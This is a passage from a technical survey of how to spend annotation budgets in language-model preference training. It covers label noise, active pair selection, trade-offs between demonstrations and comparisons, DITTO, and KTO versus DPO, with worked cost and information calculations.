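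Real datasets can do much worse than this rule predicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of openly released reward models, reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a seed set produced almost no gain. Under the rule, 12 million comparisons with 40% random flips would still be as useful as 480,000 clean ones, so the extra comparisons must have had some other fault, such as repeating the seed set or containing systematic errors. After curation, 290,000 comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The project's annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 10,000 labels would cost $1,000 to $7,000, and collecting enough extra labels to make up for 20% random flips would raise that to $2,800 to $19,400.

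### Noise and generalisation across losses

Im and Li derived the same factor in a different way. Their theorem covers a family of losses that are functions of $\beta m$. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO uses a squared loss that pulls $\beta m$ towards a fixed target, and SLiC uses a hinge loss that is zero once $\beta m$ exceeds 1. Im and Li analysed the model over a limited number of training steps, because developers usually stop early to avoid overfitting. Many other theories of learning assume that training continues until the loss is almost as low as possible.

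In their setting, prompts belong to two groups with opposite correct answers, and the model's internal representations of each group cluster around their own direction. Let $k$ measure how tight the clusters are. If the two directions are far enough apart, the error rate on new examples stays close to zero as long as

$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-C\,\frac{2+k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. Solving for $n$ shows that when clusters are loose, the number of comparisons has to grow at least as fast as $1/\big(k^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithms. Halving $k$ therefore costs as much data as raising the flip rate from zero to 25%. Almost the same result holds when errors fall mainly on close calls. Im and Li also expect the theorem to apply when some labels are likelier to flip than others, with ε as the average rate, but an adversary who picks which labels to corrupt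 could do more harm.

They checked the theorem by training a linear model on simulated data with 512 features, 100 times for each setting. They varied the flip rate from 0% to 50%, the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 and the tightness of the clusters. With all three losses, more examples or tighter clusters made accuracy fall more slowly as the flip rate rose.

Im and Li measured the distance between the two groups' average representations in Llama models. For statements about removing safety precautions, it was 3.3 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. For statements about acausal trade, it was 10.3 and 19.5. Tolerance of noise was higher when the groups were better separated, so Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and using a noise-robust loss if it is small. The theorem covers a narrow task, in which every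 prompt in a group has the same one-token correct answer. It doesn't cover long responses or methods that collect new feedback during training.

### Choosing pairs to label

A buyer can also get more from each label by choosing which pairs to label. By the Fisher information formula, one label adds $p(1-p)\,uu^{\top}$ to the information. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time. The factor $uu^{\top}$ grows with the difference between the responses, and it helps most when earlier pairs have hardly varied in the same features. Random selection takes neither factor into account. Uncertainty-based selection picks pairs that the model cannot confidently rank, and exploration-based selection focuses on uncertainty that could change which response the model ranks best.

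Zhao and Jun showed that uncertainty about the size of a score gap is a poor guide to which pairs to label if the goal is to rank every pair correctly. If a gap could be anywhere from 2 to 6, it is already clear which response is better. Their method labels the pair with the largest value of $D-|\hat g|$, where $\hat g$ is the estimated gap and $D$ is the half-width of its confidence interval. In one constructed example, $d$ pairs each depend on a different feature, and all have a gap of 1 except the last, whose gap is a small number $\delta$. A method that uses only the width of the intervals needs on the order of $d/\delta^2$ labels, while theirs needs $d+1/\delta^2$. With 100 pairs and $\delta=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, ranking near-ties correctly may not improve the final model much, because either response would do. Zhao and Jun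 leave open how gains in the reward model affect the language model trained on it.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared eight ways of choosing pairs and scoring the results. They simulated 100 items with normally distributed true values, used between 500 and 20,000 comparisons, and measured how well the estimated values correlated with the true ones, averaging over 100 random seeds. Swiss InfoGain, their best method for small and medium numbers of comparisons, uses the format of a chess tournament. After each round it updates the scores and pairs items for which $p(1-p)$ is high, where $p$ is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Choosing pairs at random and fitting a Bradley–Terry model took more than 17,500 comparisons to beat it, which the paper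 reports as about 86% greater data efficiency for Swiss InfoGain.

Choosing better pairs can explain only a small part of that saving. In a population with this spread, a random pair carries about two thirds as much information as an evenly matched one, so perfect selection should save at most a third of the labels if the Bradley–Terry fit is efficient. This estimate leaves out the information in ties, which the simulation allowed. The Bradley–Terry baseline probably used its comparisons inefficiently. The task also differs from training a language model, because 2,500 comparisons of 100 items show the annotator each item 50 times on average, and the results don't have to generalise to new items.

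Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, tested exploration on language models trained with DPO. For each prompt, their method computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how often the best available response would beat a typical one. It selects the prompts where these estimates differ most and has the most promising response compared with a random one. For a simplified version, they proved that if scores are linear, the loss from following the learned policy on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/\sqrt n$.

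Mehta and colleagues estimated a language model's uncertainty with dropout, disabling random parts of the network and measuring how much its predictions changed. They ran eight experiments that paired GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B or Llama 3 8B with datasets of dialogue, Reddit answers, haikus and quiz questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged the results in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first response. They report gains of over 13% relative to baselines under a limited label budget, mostly late in training, but describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could run only a few random seeds. These gains are in quality at a fixed label budget, so they don't show how many labels a developer would save.

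The largest reduction in labels in a realistic setting comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. They simulated the annotators with a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The Gemma model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A set of 100 small networks attached to a second reward model predicted the winner of every possible pair of responses, and the method requested a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most. It updated the second reward model and the Gemma model after every 64 labels.

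With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary two-stage RLHF trained on 200,000. The tenfold reduction comes from both selecting which pairs to label and collecting comparisons from the policy as it improves, whereas the ordinary version collected them all from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues also tested continual updating with random pairs and found that it helped considerably, and that selecting the pairs helped further. With continual updating, performance collapsed partway through training until they added a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal.

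They extrapolate that a million labels would work as well as a billion by fitting the win rate $w$ with the curve $w(n)=1-\tfrac12(n/a)^{-b}$, where the constants $a$ and $b$ describe how fast a method learns. When $b$ is small, the curve is almost flat, so a modest gain in quality looks like an enormous reduction in the number of labels needed. If $b$ were 0.1, ten times as many labels would raise the win rate only from 70% to 76%. Real annotators' labels may also be less helpful than the simulated ones, which followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and came from the same reward model that judged the final win rate.

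*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in DPO with continually refreshed responses and found no such benefit. The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on samples of 10,000 examples, using judges that ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. It did prevent some failures. When Gemma 2B was trained on harmlessness data, scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with random pairs, depending on the judge, but hardly changed with active selection. The runs behind that average varied widely, and a few collapsed.

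The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Oh and colleagues chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is the absolute value of $\beta m$ because the sign depends on the label. The model already ranks those pairs most confidently, so a label will often confirm what it has learned. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which 100 predictors disagreed. They also used a separate reward model, reporting that their attempts without one were not competitive, and their largest budget was 20 times that of Oh and colleagues. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) supports this reading, since it found that pairs with small predicted reward differences worked better. It also found that spending more of the budget in early rounds helped. A developer using continually refreshed responses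 should therefore use random pairs by default, and test active selection on a small budget before building the infrastructure for it.

Generating more candidate responses is another way to get more from each label. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons that include the best of $N$ responses, and recommends a larger $N$ when human labels are scarce and a smaller one when AI judges make labels cheap. The paper gives $\lceil\log_2N\rceil$ as the maximum number of comparisons a knockout tournament needs to find the best response, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven comparisons, so the savings depend on whether an annotator can pick the best response at a glance, as with images.

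### Whether uncertain pairs are also the noisiest

If a gold score defines the right answer, selecting near-ties selects noisy labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability and the difference in score between the two responses. When the scores differ by 0.1, even a careful annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the lower-scoring response 47.5% of the time.

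This kind of error is not a reason to avoid near-ties, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for the disagreement and uses it as evidence that the gap is small. For the same reason, the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule applies only to flips beyond the disagreement that Bradley–Terry already predicts. A 20% noise rate estimated from how often annotators disagree includes many near-ties, so multiplying the number of comparisons by 2.8 would overstate how many more the noise requires.

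Extra label flips that affect all pairs equally strengthen the case for asking about close calls. Without flips, a label on an evenly matched pair carries 2.4 times as much information as one on a pair with a gap of 2, assuming that the responses differ equally in their features. With 20% flips on both, it carries 4.5 times as much, because a few surprising labels could be flips and so no longer show that the gap is small.

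The ranking reverses if annotators get careless enough on hard choices. With 5% extra flips on the clear pair and 30% on the even one, the clear pair is worth about 1.7 times as much. The two are worth the same when the even pair's extra flip rate is about 24%. Hard pairs may also take longer to judge, and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* did not count that time. Before spending a budget on close calls, a buyer should have annotators label a sample of easy and hard pairs twice, some weeks apart, and compare how often they contradict themselves. Some contradiction on near-ties is normal. The warning signs are hard pairs that take much more time, or that get inconsistent labels even where a panel of experts sees a clear winner.

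Selecting pairs on which several models disagree avoids the most useless near-ties. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Their method gave the lowest priority to "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", which are equally good answers, and the highest to "positive" against "Neutral". A method that looked only for predictions near 50% could pick the first pair, where $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher formula is at its maximum but $u$ is almost zero.

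*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes comparing responses to different prompts. These responses differ more in score on average, so fewer labels are wrong. The labels are not necessarily more informative, though, since a large gap is also easier to predict.

### New pairs or repeated labels

A budget of 30,000 labels is enough to label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. In the logistic model, three labels on one pair add as much total information as single labels on three similar pairs, but new pairs also vary in other features. If pairs cost nothing to produce, labeling new ones is therefore at least as good as relabeling the same ones.

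Taking a majority vote makes repeated labels look worse. With 20% flips, 30,000 single labels are worth 10,800 clean ones. If the same number of labels is used for 10,000 majority votes of three, the votes have the 10.4% error rate calculated earlier and are worth only about 6,300 clean labels. The vote discards the difference between a unanimous result and a split one, while training on all three labels separately keeps it. Collecting a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same majority with an average of 2.3 labels per pair. Even then, 10,000 collected labels are worth about 2,700 clean ones, compared with 3,600 for single labels.

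Collecting several labels per pair becomes worthwhile when pairs are expensive to produce, for example because specialists have to write the prompts. If 20% of labels are flipped, taking a majority vote of three labels gives more information per dollar than single labels once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. If the training uses every label separately instead, repeated labels give more information per dollar at any preparation cost above zero, provided that new pairs would add no variety.

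Labeling the same pair repeatedly also makes sense when only that pair can settle a question. In Zhao and Jun's example, only one pair depends on the last feature, so their method keeps collecting labels for that pair until the answer is clear. Repeated labeling makes sense for test sets too, because a wrong label there distorts every later measurement.

A large network can memorise individual flipped labels, and taking a majority vote over repeated labels leaves fewer of them to memorise. The logistic model omits this benefit of repetition because it assumes a fixed set of features and far more comparisons than features. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss of variety depends on the model and how long it trains. A developer can find out by spending part of a pilot budget on repeated labels and part on new comparisons, training on each set, and comparing the results on a carefully labelled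 test set.

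## Demonstrations or comparisons under one budget

An annotation budget can cover both demonstrations and comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to look for the best split. The main experiments started from the pretrained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and applied SFT, then DPO, on one task at a time: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving grade-school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the total and comparisons the rest.

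With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of comparisons. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. On mathematics, however, even the best mixture did only modestly better than demonstrations alone. The pattern was similar when KTO, which learns from single ratings, replaced DPO.

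The study covers models below 10 billion parameters, one task at a time, and assumes that prompts are free. Its data were also cleaner than many buyers can expect. The mathematics demonstrations were GPT-4o solutions, filtered to keep only those with the right final answer. Each helpfulness comparison paired a prompt's highest-rated response with its lowest-rated one, which leaves few close calls and probably few wrong labels. The summarisation comparisons were noisier, since they came from the OpenAI project whose labellers disagreed with its researchers on roughly a quarter of comparisons. Spending a large share of the budget on comparisons still improved results on that task.

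### The cold-start problem

When Raghavendra and colleagues trained base Llama models on comparisons alone, using DPO, the models with 1 or 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly at mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. Giving less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations raised performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%.

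To find out why, they read 50 answers from each version of the model. The instructions asked for numbered steps followed by the final number on its own line, but the base model often replied with just a word or phrase. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it attempted more reasoning but still didn't follow the format and was hardly more accurate. Its answers averaged 568 characters, against 457 in the training data. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, the model followed the format and its answers averaged 446 characters.

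One example asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, which are priced at $33 and $66. The base model answered $200 without showing any steps. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons began listing steps and then repeated the same meaningless line. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations laid out its steps correctly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it and got $94. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons reached the right answer, $104. A single problem proves little, but it illustrates how demonstrations may teach a model the form of a solution and comparisons may make the solution more accurate.

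Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the reference model. DPO penalizes the policy for moving away from this model, and a base model that rarely reasons in steps is a poor starting point. When they lowered β to weaken the penalty, mathematics scores rose only slightly, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

The comparisons are a likely second cause. Both responses in each mathematics pair came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so both usually set out their steps. A feature that both responses share cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so training on such a pair can teach a model that one worked solution is better than another, but not that a worked solution is better than a bare answer. KTO has the same problem, because splitting the pair labels the same layout once as good and once as bad. A few demonstrations solve the problem by making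 worked solutions the model's normal output, so that the comparisons concern responses it might write.

This also means that the comparisons-only runs in mathematics relied on demonstrations. Training the model that wrote the responses took 1,000 of them, which weren't counted in the budget. A buyer with no data could instead compare the base model's own answers, which would at least include some bare ones.

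### The same mixtures in dollars

Counting every example as one unit ignores the difference in price between demonstrations and comparisons. At GPT-4o's prices in February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for each comparison. For human work, they quote earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe the human price ratio of demonstrations to comparisons as between 2:1 and 1:1, but those figures give between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1, so a human demonstration could be cheaper than a comparison. The demonstration price comes from a 2021 paper about building benchmarks, and a long answer from an expert would cost far more.

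| Purchase | GPT-4o annotation | Human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demonstrations | $2.30 | $500–1,000 |
| 10,000 comparisons | $11.00 | $6,700 |
| 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons | $12.20 | $6,530–7,030 |
| 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons | $7.00 | $3,140–3,760 |
| 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | $40.00 | $10,850–18,350 |

The last two purchases gave equal results on three tasks, but the larger one, with four times as many examples, costs 5.7 times as much with GPT-4o and 3.5 to 4.9 times as much with human annotators. Replacing 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons with demonstrations avoids the cold start and adds only $1.20 to the GPT-4o bill. With human annotators, the same change could save up to $170 or add up to $330.

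Raghavendra and colleagues also redrew their curves for mathematics and instruction following at other price ratios, with a demonstration costing anywhere from ten times as much as a comparison to a fifth as much. Beyond a small initial set, demonstrations were worth buying only when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

When a model does the annotation, the cost of training also matters. Raghavendra and colleagues report that one hour on a $1.75-an-hour GPU was enough to train on 10,000 examples. They give this as $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175, or 16% of the price of a synthetic comparison. After about six training runs on the same comparisons, a developer would have spent as much on computing as on the labels.

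Wrong labels raise the effective price of comparisons because a buyer needs more of them to get the same information. By the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, 20% random flips multiply the number needed by 2.8, so the information in one clean comparison costs about $0.0031 from GPT-4o and $1.86 from people. A demonstration would then cost about three quarters as much from GPT-4o, and between a quarter and half as much from people. A buyer with unreliable annotators should therefore test a mixture with more demonstrations than these experiments favour, provided the demonstrations are good.

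### A handful of demonstrations from one person

Demonstrations have a larger advantage when the aim is to match one person's taste, because nobody will label thousands of comparisons to get better email drafts. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced DITTO, short for Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization, which works from fewer than ten demonstrations. It turns them into comparisons in a repeated cycle:

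1. A short round of SFT on the demonstrations produces the starting policy, which also serves as a fixed reference model.
2. The policy writes several new responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. The method labels each demonstration as better than the policy's responses. It also labels responses from later versions of the policy as better than those from earlier versions.
4. DPO trains the policy on these comparisons, and the cycle returns to step 2.

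In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with an output from the current policy, 20% pair a demonstration with an output from an earlier version, and 10% pair outputs from two versions of the policy. Nobody labels these comparisons. Updating the reference model in every cycle, instead of keeping it fixed, cut the win rate from 70% to 46%.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven demonstrations from each. They fine-tuned an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B and asked GPT-4 which outputs sounded more like the author. Averaged over all opponents, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons and SFT won 65%. In a blind study, 16 people each wrote four demonstrations and then judged emails on new topics. DITTO won 69% of those comparisons, SFT won 56%, GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt won 52%, and GPT-4 with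 prompts the participants wrote themselves won 47%.

One of the researchers also labelled 500 comparisons to see whether they could replace his or her four demonstrations. When both responses in each pair came from the original Mistral model, DPO on the 500 comparisons produced no improvement relative to DITTO. Neither response sounded like the researcher, so choosing between them revealed little about the desired style. This is the cold-start problem again, in a model that could already follow instructions. When the pairs came from a model fine-tuned on the four demonstrations, the comparisons helped, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO. At $0.67 each, 500 comparisons cost $335, so they would be cheaper than the four demonstrations only if each demonstration cost more than about $84. The test involved only one person, who had also helped design the method.

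DITTO suits narrow tasks. Gains slowed after about three demonstrations, and the fine-tuned models lost some general abilities. When asked to write a program, they often replied that they had no idea how to write code. Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by switching off the fine-tuned weights for unrelated requests. The method needs a model that can already follow instructions, because a handful of emails can't teach both instruction following and a personal style.

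### How much each item reveals

A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison, because someone who writes an answer implicitly rejects every other answer rather than just one, but this advantage depends on how reliably people choose. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people guiding a robot across a grid of coloured squares while the robot inferred how much each colour was worth. The simulated person chose each option with probability proportional to $e^{b\,\times\,\text{value}}$. The number $b$, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, measures reliability: at zero the choice is random, and at high values the person almost always picks the best option. Using the same $b$ for both types of query, Ghosal and colleagues computed how much the best available query of each type would reduce the robot's uncertainty.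 Demonstrations were more informative at high $b$, and comparisons were more informative at low $b$.

A small example shows why. Suppose a developer wants to learn whether a reader prefers short or long answers, and formal or casual ones. There are 100 possible responses. Four are relevant, one for each combination of length and tone, and score one point for each feature the reader likes. The other 96 are irrelevant and score zero. A comparison between a short and a long answer in the same tone is about length only, and the reader gets it right with probability $q$. A demonstration is a choice from all 100. If it lands on a relevant response, it says as much as two comparisons, one about length and one about tone. If it lands on an irrelevant one, it says nothing. Working out the probabilities gives

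$$\frac{\text{information in a demonstration}}{\text{information in a comparison}}=\frac{2}{1+96(1-q)^2}$$

When a reader is right 95% of the time, each demonstration they give is worth 1.6 comparisons. At about 90% accuracy a demonstration is worth one comparison, and at 80% it is worth 0.4.

The advantage of comparisons depends on someone having picked a useful pair; two responses drawn at random from the 100 would both be irrelevant 92% of the time. The model of carelessness is also a poor fit for written demonstrations, because a tired annotator writes a weaker answer, not a random one. Ghosal and colleagues leave out the time and effort that each type of feedback takes, so a buyer has to add them in. Their result is still a reason to measure reliability separately for each type. In their study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult, while the comparisons were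 almost all correct. Estimating $b$ from each person's past feedback made the robot's inferences from demonstrations more accurate. Overestimating $b$ did more harm than underestimating it, because the robot then treated mistakes as strong evidence. SFT has a similar problem when it copies every demonstration as if it were ideal.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) proves a result that appears to favour comparisons even when people make no mistakes. It studies machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the true reward selects feedback for a learner. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, measured by the share of possible rewards that remain consistent with the feedback. Demonstrations show only that the best behaviour beats its alternatives from the same starting point,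 while comparisons can also rank two mediocre behaviours against each other.

The order was reversed when feedback was limited. In a small grid world, Larian and colleagues gave the learner between 1 and 20 randomly drawn pieces of feedback, and demonstrations left less ambiguity at every budget. Comparisons came close only from about 15 onwards. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never errs. Because of the second assumption, the result can't be used to judge tolerance of noise. The learner discards any reward that contradicts a single label, so one flipped comparison could eliminate the true reward.

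Less ambiguity may not improve behaviour either. Learning which of two bad answers is worse doesn't help a model that can already produce a good one, although it could help on new prompts where every available answer is flawed. When Larian and colleagues selected the feedback carefully instead of at random, demonstrations and comparisons both led to optimal behaviour in unseen grid worlds.

### Poor demonstrations and swapped comparisons

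Demonstrations can be wrong too. SFT trains the model to reproduce poor demonstrations in proportion to their share of the data, but later training on comparisons can correct this by lowering the probability of poor answers. No later stage corrects the errors from swapped comparisons, because comparisons are used in the final stage of training.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tested both kinds of error. They first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In some runs they replaced good demonstrations with text from the untrained model and left the comparisons unchanged. The resulting policies earned less reward than policies trained on good demonstrations when they stayed close to the reference model, but caught up once the KL divergence from it passed about 10. With only poor demonstrations,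 a β of 0.01 worked better than 0.1, because it let the policy move further from its bad starting point.

They repeated the test with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, using rejected responses as demonstrations. The best value of β fell as they included more of these responses. This is a mild form of corruption, since many rejected responses in that dataset are nearly as good as the preferred ones, and some are better.

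Wu and colleagues also used the film reviews to test swapped comparisons, flipping 10%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. Reward rose more slowly during training and ended lower. At 40%, lowering β didn't restore the performance reached with clean labels. Raising β, as Gao and colleagues tried, doesn't generally help either, because flipped comparisons weaken or reverse the signal about which way the policy should move. If a developer has both poor demonstrations and wrong comparisons, lowering β to move the policy away from the demonstrations also gives the wrong comparisons more influence over it. These experiments used small, old models, and they don't show how the two kinds of error interact because they corrupted only one stage at a time.

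For a large project, the evidence favours using a small set of demonstrations that show the right format, even if some are mediocre, and spending most of the checking effort on the comparisons. With DITTO, most of that effort should go to the demonstrations instead, because the method builds its comparisons from them. With seven demonstrations, each one supplies the preferred response in about 13% of comparisons. If one demonstration is worse than what the model would have written, most of its comparisons prefer the worse response, and DITTO has no other labels to outweigh them.

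## Ratings, AI judges and automatic checks in place of human comparisons

A developer who has paid for a few demonstrations still needs data that distinguishes good answers from poor ones, and human comparisons are expensive. Users of a deployed model already rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, an AI judge can label a pair of answers for a fraction of a cent, and a program can check a sum for almost nothing. All three sources make mistakes, and systematic errors can do more harm than a larger number of random ones.

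### Good and bad marks on single responses

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each response, the method calculates how far the policy has raised its probability compared with such a point, $z_0$:

$$z=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\right),\qquad \text{loss}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)&\text{for a good mark}\\ \lambda_U\,\big(1-\sigma(-z)\big)&\text{for a bad mark}\end{cases}$$

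The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If the policy raises the probability of good responses in a crude way, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves, so the policy has to learn what makes those responses good. Sampling new responses to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ both default to 1.

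An annotator who rates single responses reads one answer instead of two, and ratings from ordinary users cost nothing extra. Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, with only one response per prompt. This cut the training data by 72%, yet KTO's win rate was 63%, compared with 60% for DPO trained on the full data. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the safest reading is that the two did about equally well. With Llama 7B, KTO still matched or beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good responses.

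When good marks are scarce, the recommended weighting raises $\lambda_D$ until the good marks together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. This also gives mistaken good marks more weight. Suppose users see 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, and press the wrong button 5% of the time. They give good marks to 950 good responses and 500 bad ones, so about a third of the good marks are wrong. Under the recommended weighting, each of these wrong marks counts 7 to 10 times as much as a bad mark.

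Splitting a comparison into two ratings adds another kind of error, because the losing answer is marked bad even when both answers were good. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

### Whether KTO should tolerate more noise than DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO should work better when preference data are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory. One reason is that DPO gives more weight to examples that conflict strongly with the policy, while KTO gives them little. In the planet example, DPO came to weight a flipped record about seven times as heavily as a correct one. KTO weights each example by $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 when $z$ is zero and shrinks towards zero as $z$ moves away in either direction. When $z$ for "Mercury" reaches 2, a correct good mark and a mistaken bad mark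 both have a weight of about 0.10, which falls to about 0.02 when $z$ reaches 4.

The case for KTO is stronger still when errors are purely random. If each mark is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, both weights are 1 and $z_0$ stays fixed, the expected loss on a response that deserves a good mark is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(z)=(1-\varepsilon)-(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)$$

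Raising $z$ lowers this loss for any $\varepsilon$ below 50%, so the flips multiply the speed of learning by $1-2\varepsilon$ without changing its target. In DPO, however, random flips shrink the margin that training settles at.

This protection is absent at the start of training, when $z$ is zero for every response and wrong marks have as much weight as correct ones. The policy has to learn from other examples that a mark is wrong before the loss can discount it. If a large network memorises the wrong mark before then, it gets no protection.

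The loss also reduces the weight of correct labels that are hard to learn, just as it does for mistaken ones. A response marked good with a $z$ of −4 has only 7% of its initial weight, whether the annotator or the policy is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may therefore underfit complex data, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. Halving $\beta$ would move that response's $z$ to −2 and restore its weight to 42% of the initial value. It would do the same for mislabelled responses, so lowering $\beta$ to reduce underfitting also removes some of the protection from noise.

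Their other argument concerns annotators who contradict each other. Suppose that 60% prefer response $a$ to response $b$. With $\beta=0.1$, by the same arithmetic as in the planet example, the best policy under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of $a$ over $b$ by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model favoured $b$ by 100 to 1, which is not unusual for long responses, the DPO policy would still favour $b$, the minority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update raises the likelihood of the majority's choice relative to the other.

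However, that compares the point where DPO stops with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves towards the majority's choice in this example, but stops early because its objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Halving $\beta$ would increase the multiplier to more than 3,000. KTO also has no advantage when preferences form a true cycle, with $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$. Each response then gets one good mark and one bad mark, which cancel out, and DPO doesn't favour any of the three either.

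The experimental support is indirect. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, and it reached 53.5% accuracy on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. When they replaced KTO's curve with a logarithmic one like DPO's, which keeps giving heavy weight to examples the policy gets wrong, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Discounting those examples therefore seems to account for most of KTO's advantage. They didn't flip any labels, so the results don't show whether the discounted examples were mislabelled. A direct test would need to train both methods on the same data with flipped labels.

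### Six kinds of feedback in simulated control tasks

Good and bad marks are only one alternative to comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks: six in which a jointed body learns to walk, run or swim, three driving tasks and one robot-arm task. Trained agents and the tasks' true rewards stood in for people and supplied:

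- ratings of a clip of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations of expert behaviour
- corrections, which pair a clip with a better version of it
- descriptions, which give a score to a type of situation and action
- comparisons of two descriptions

Each kind of feedback had about 10,000 items, and clips lasted up to 50 steps. Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind, then a new agent on each reward model, using five separately generated datasets. They added noise to the true rewards and derived the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the noisy values, so most of the flipped comparisons were between clips with similar true rewards. They added noise to demonstrations by perturbing the recorded positions and actions.

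Without noise, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most correlation with the true reward. Those trained on descriptions were more stable, and the resulting agents got much worse with noise only on the swimming task. Reward models trained on demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward even without noise, but changed less as noise increased.

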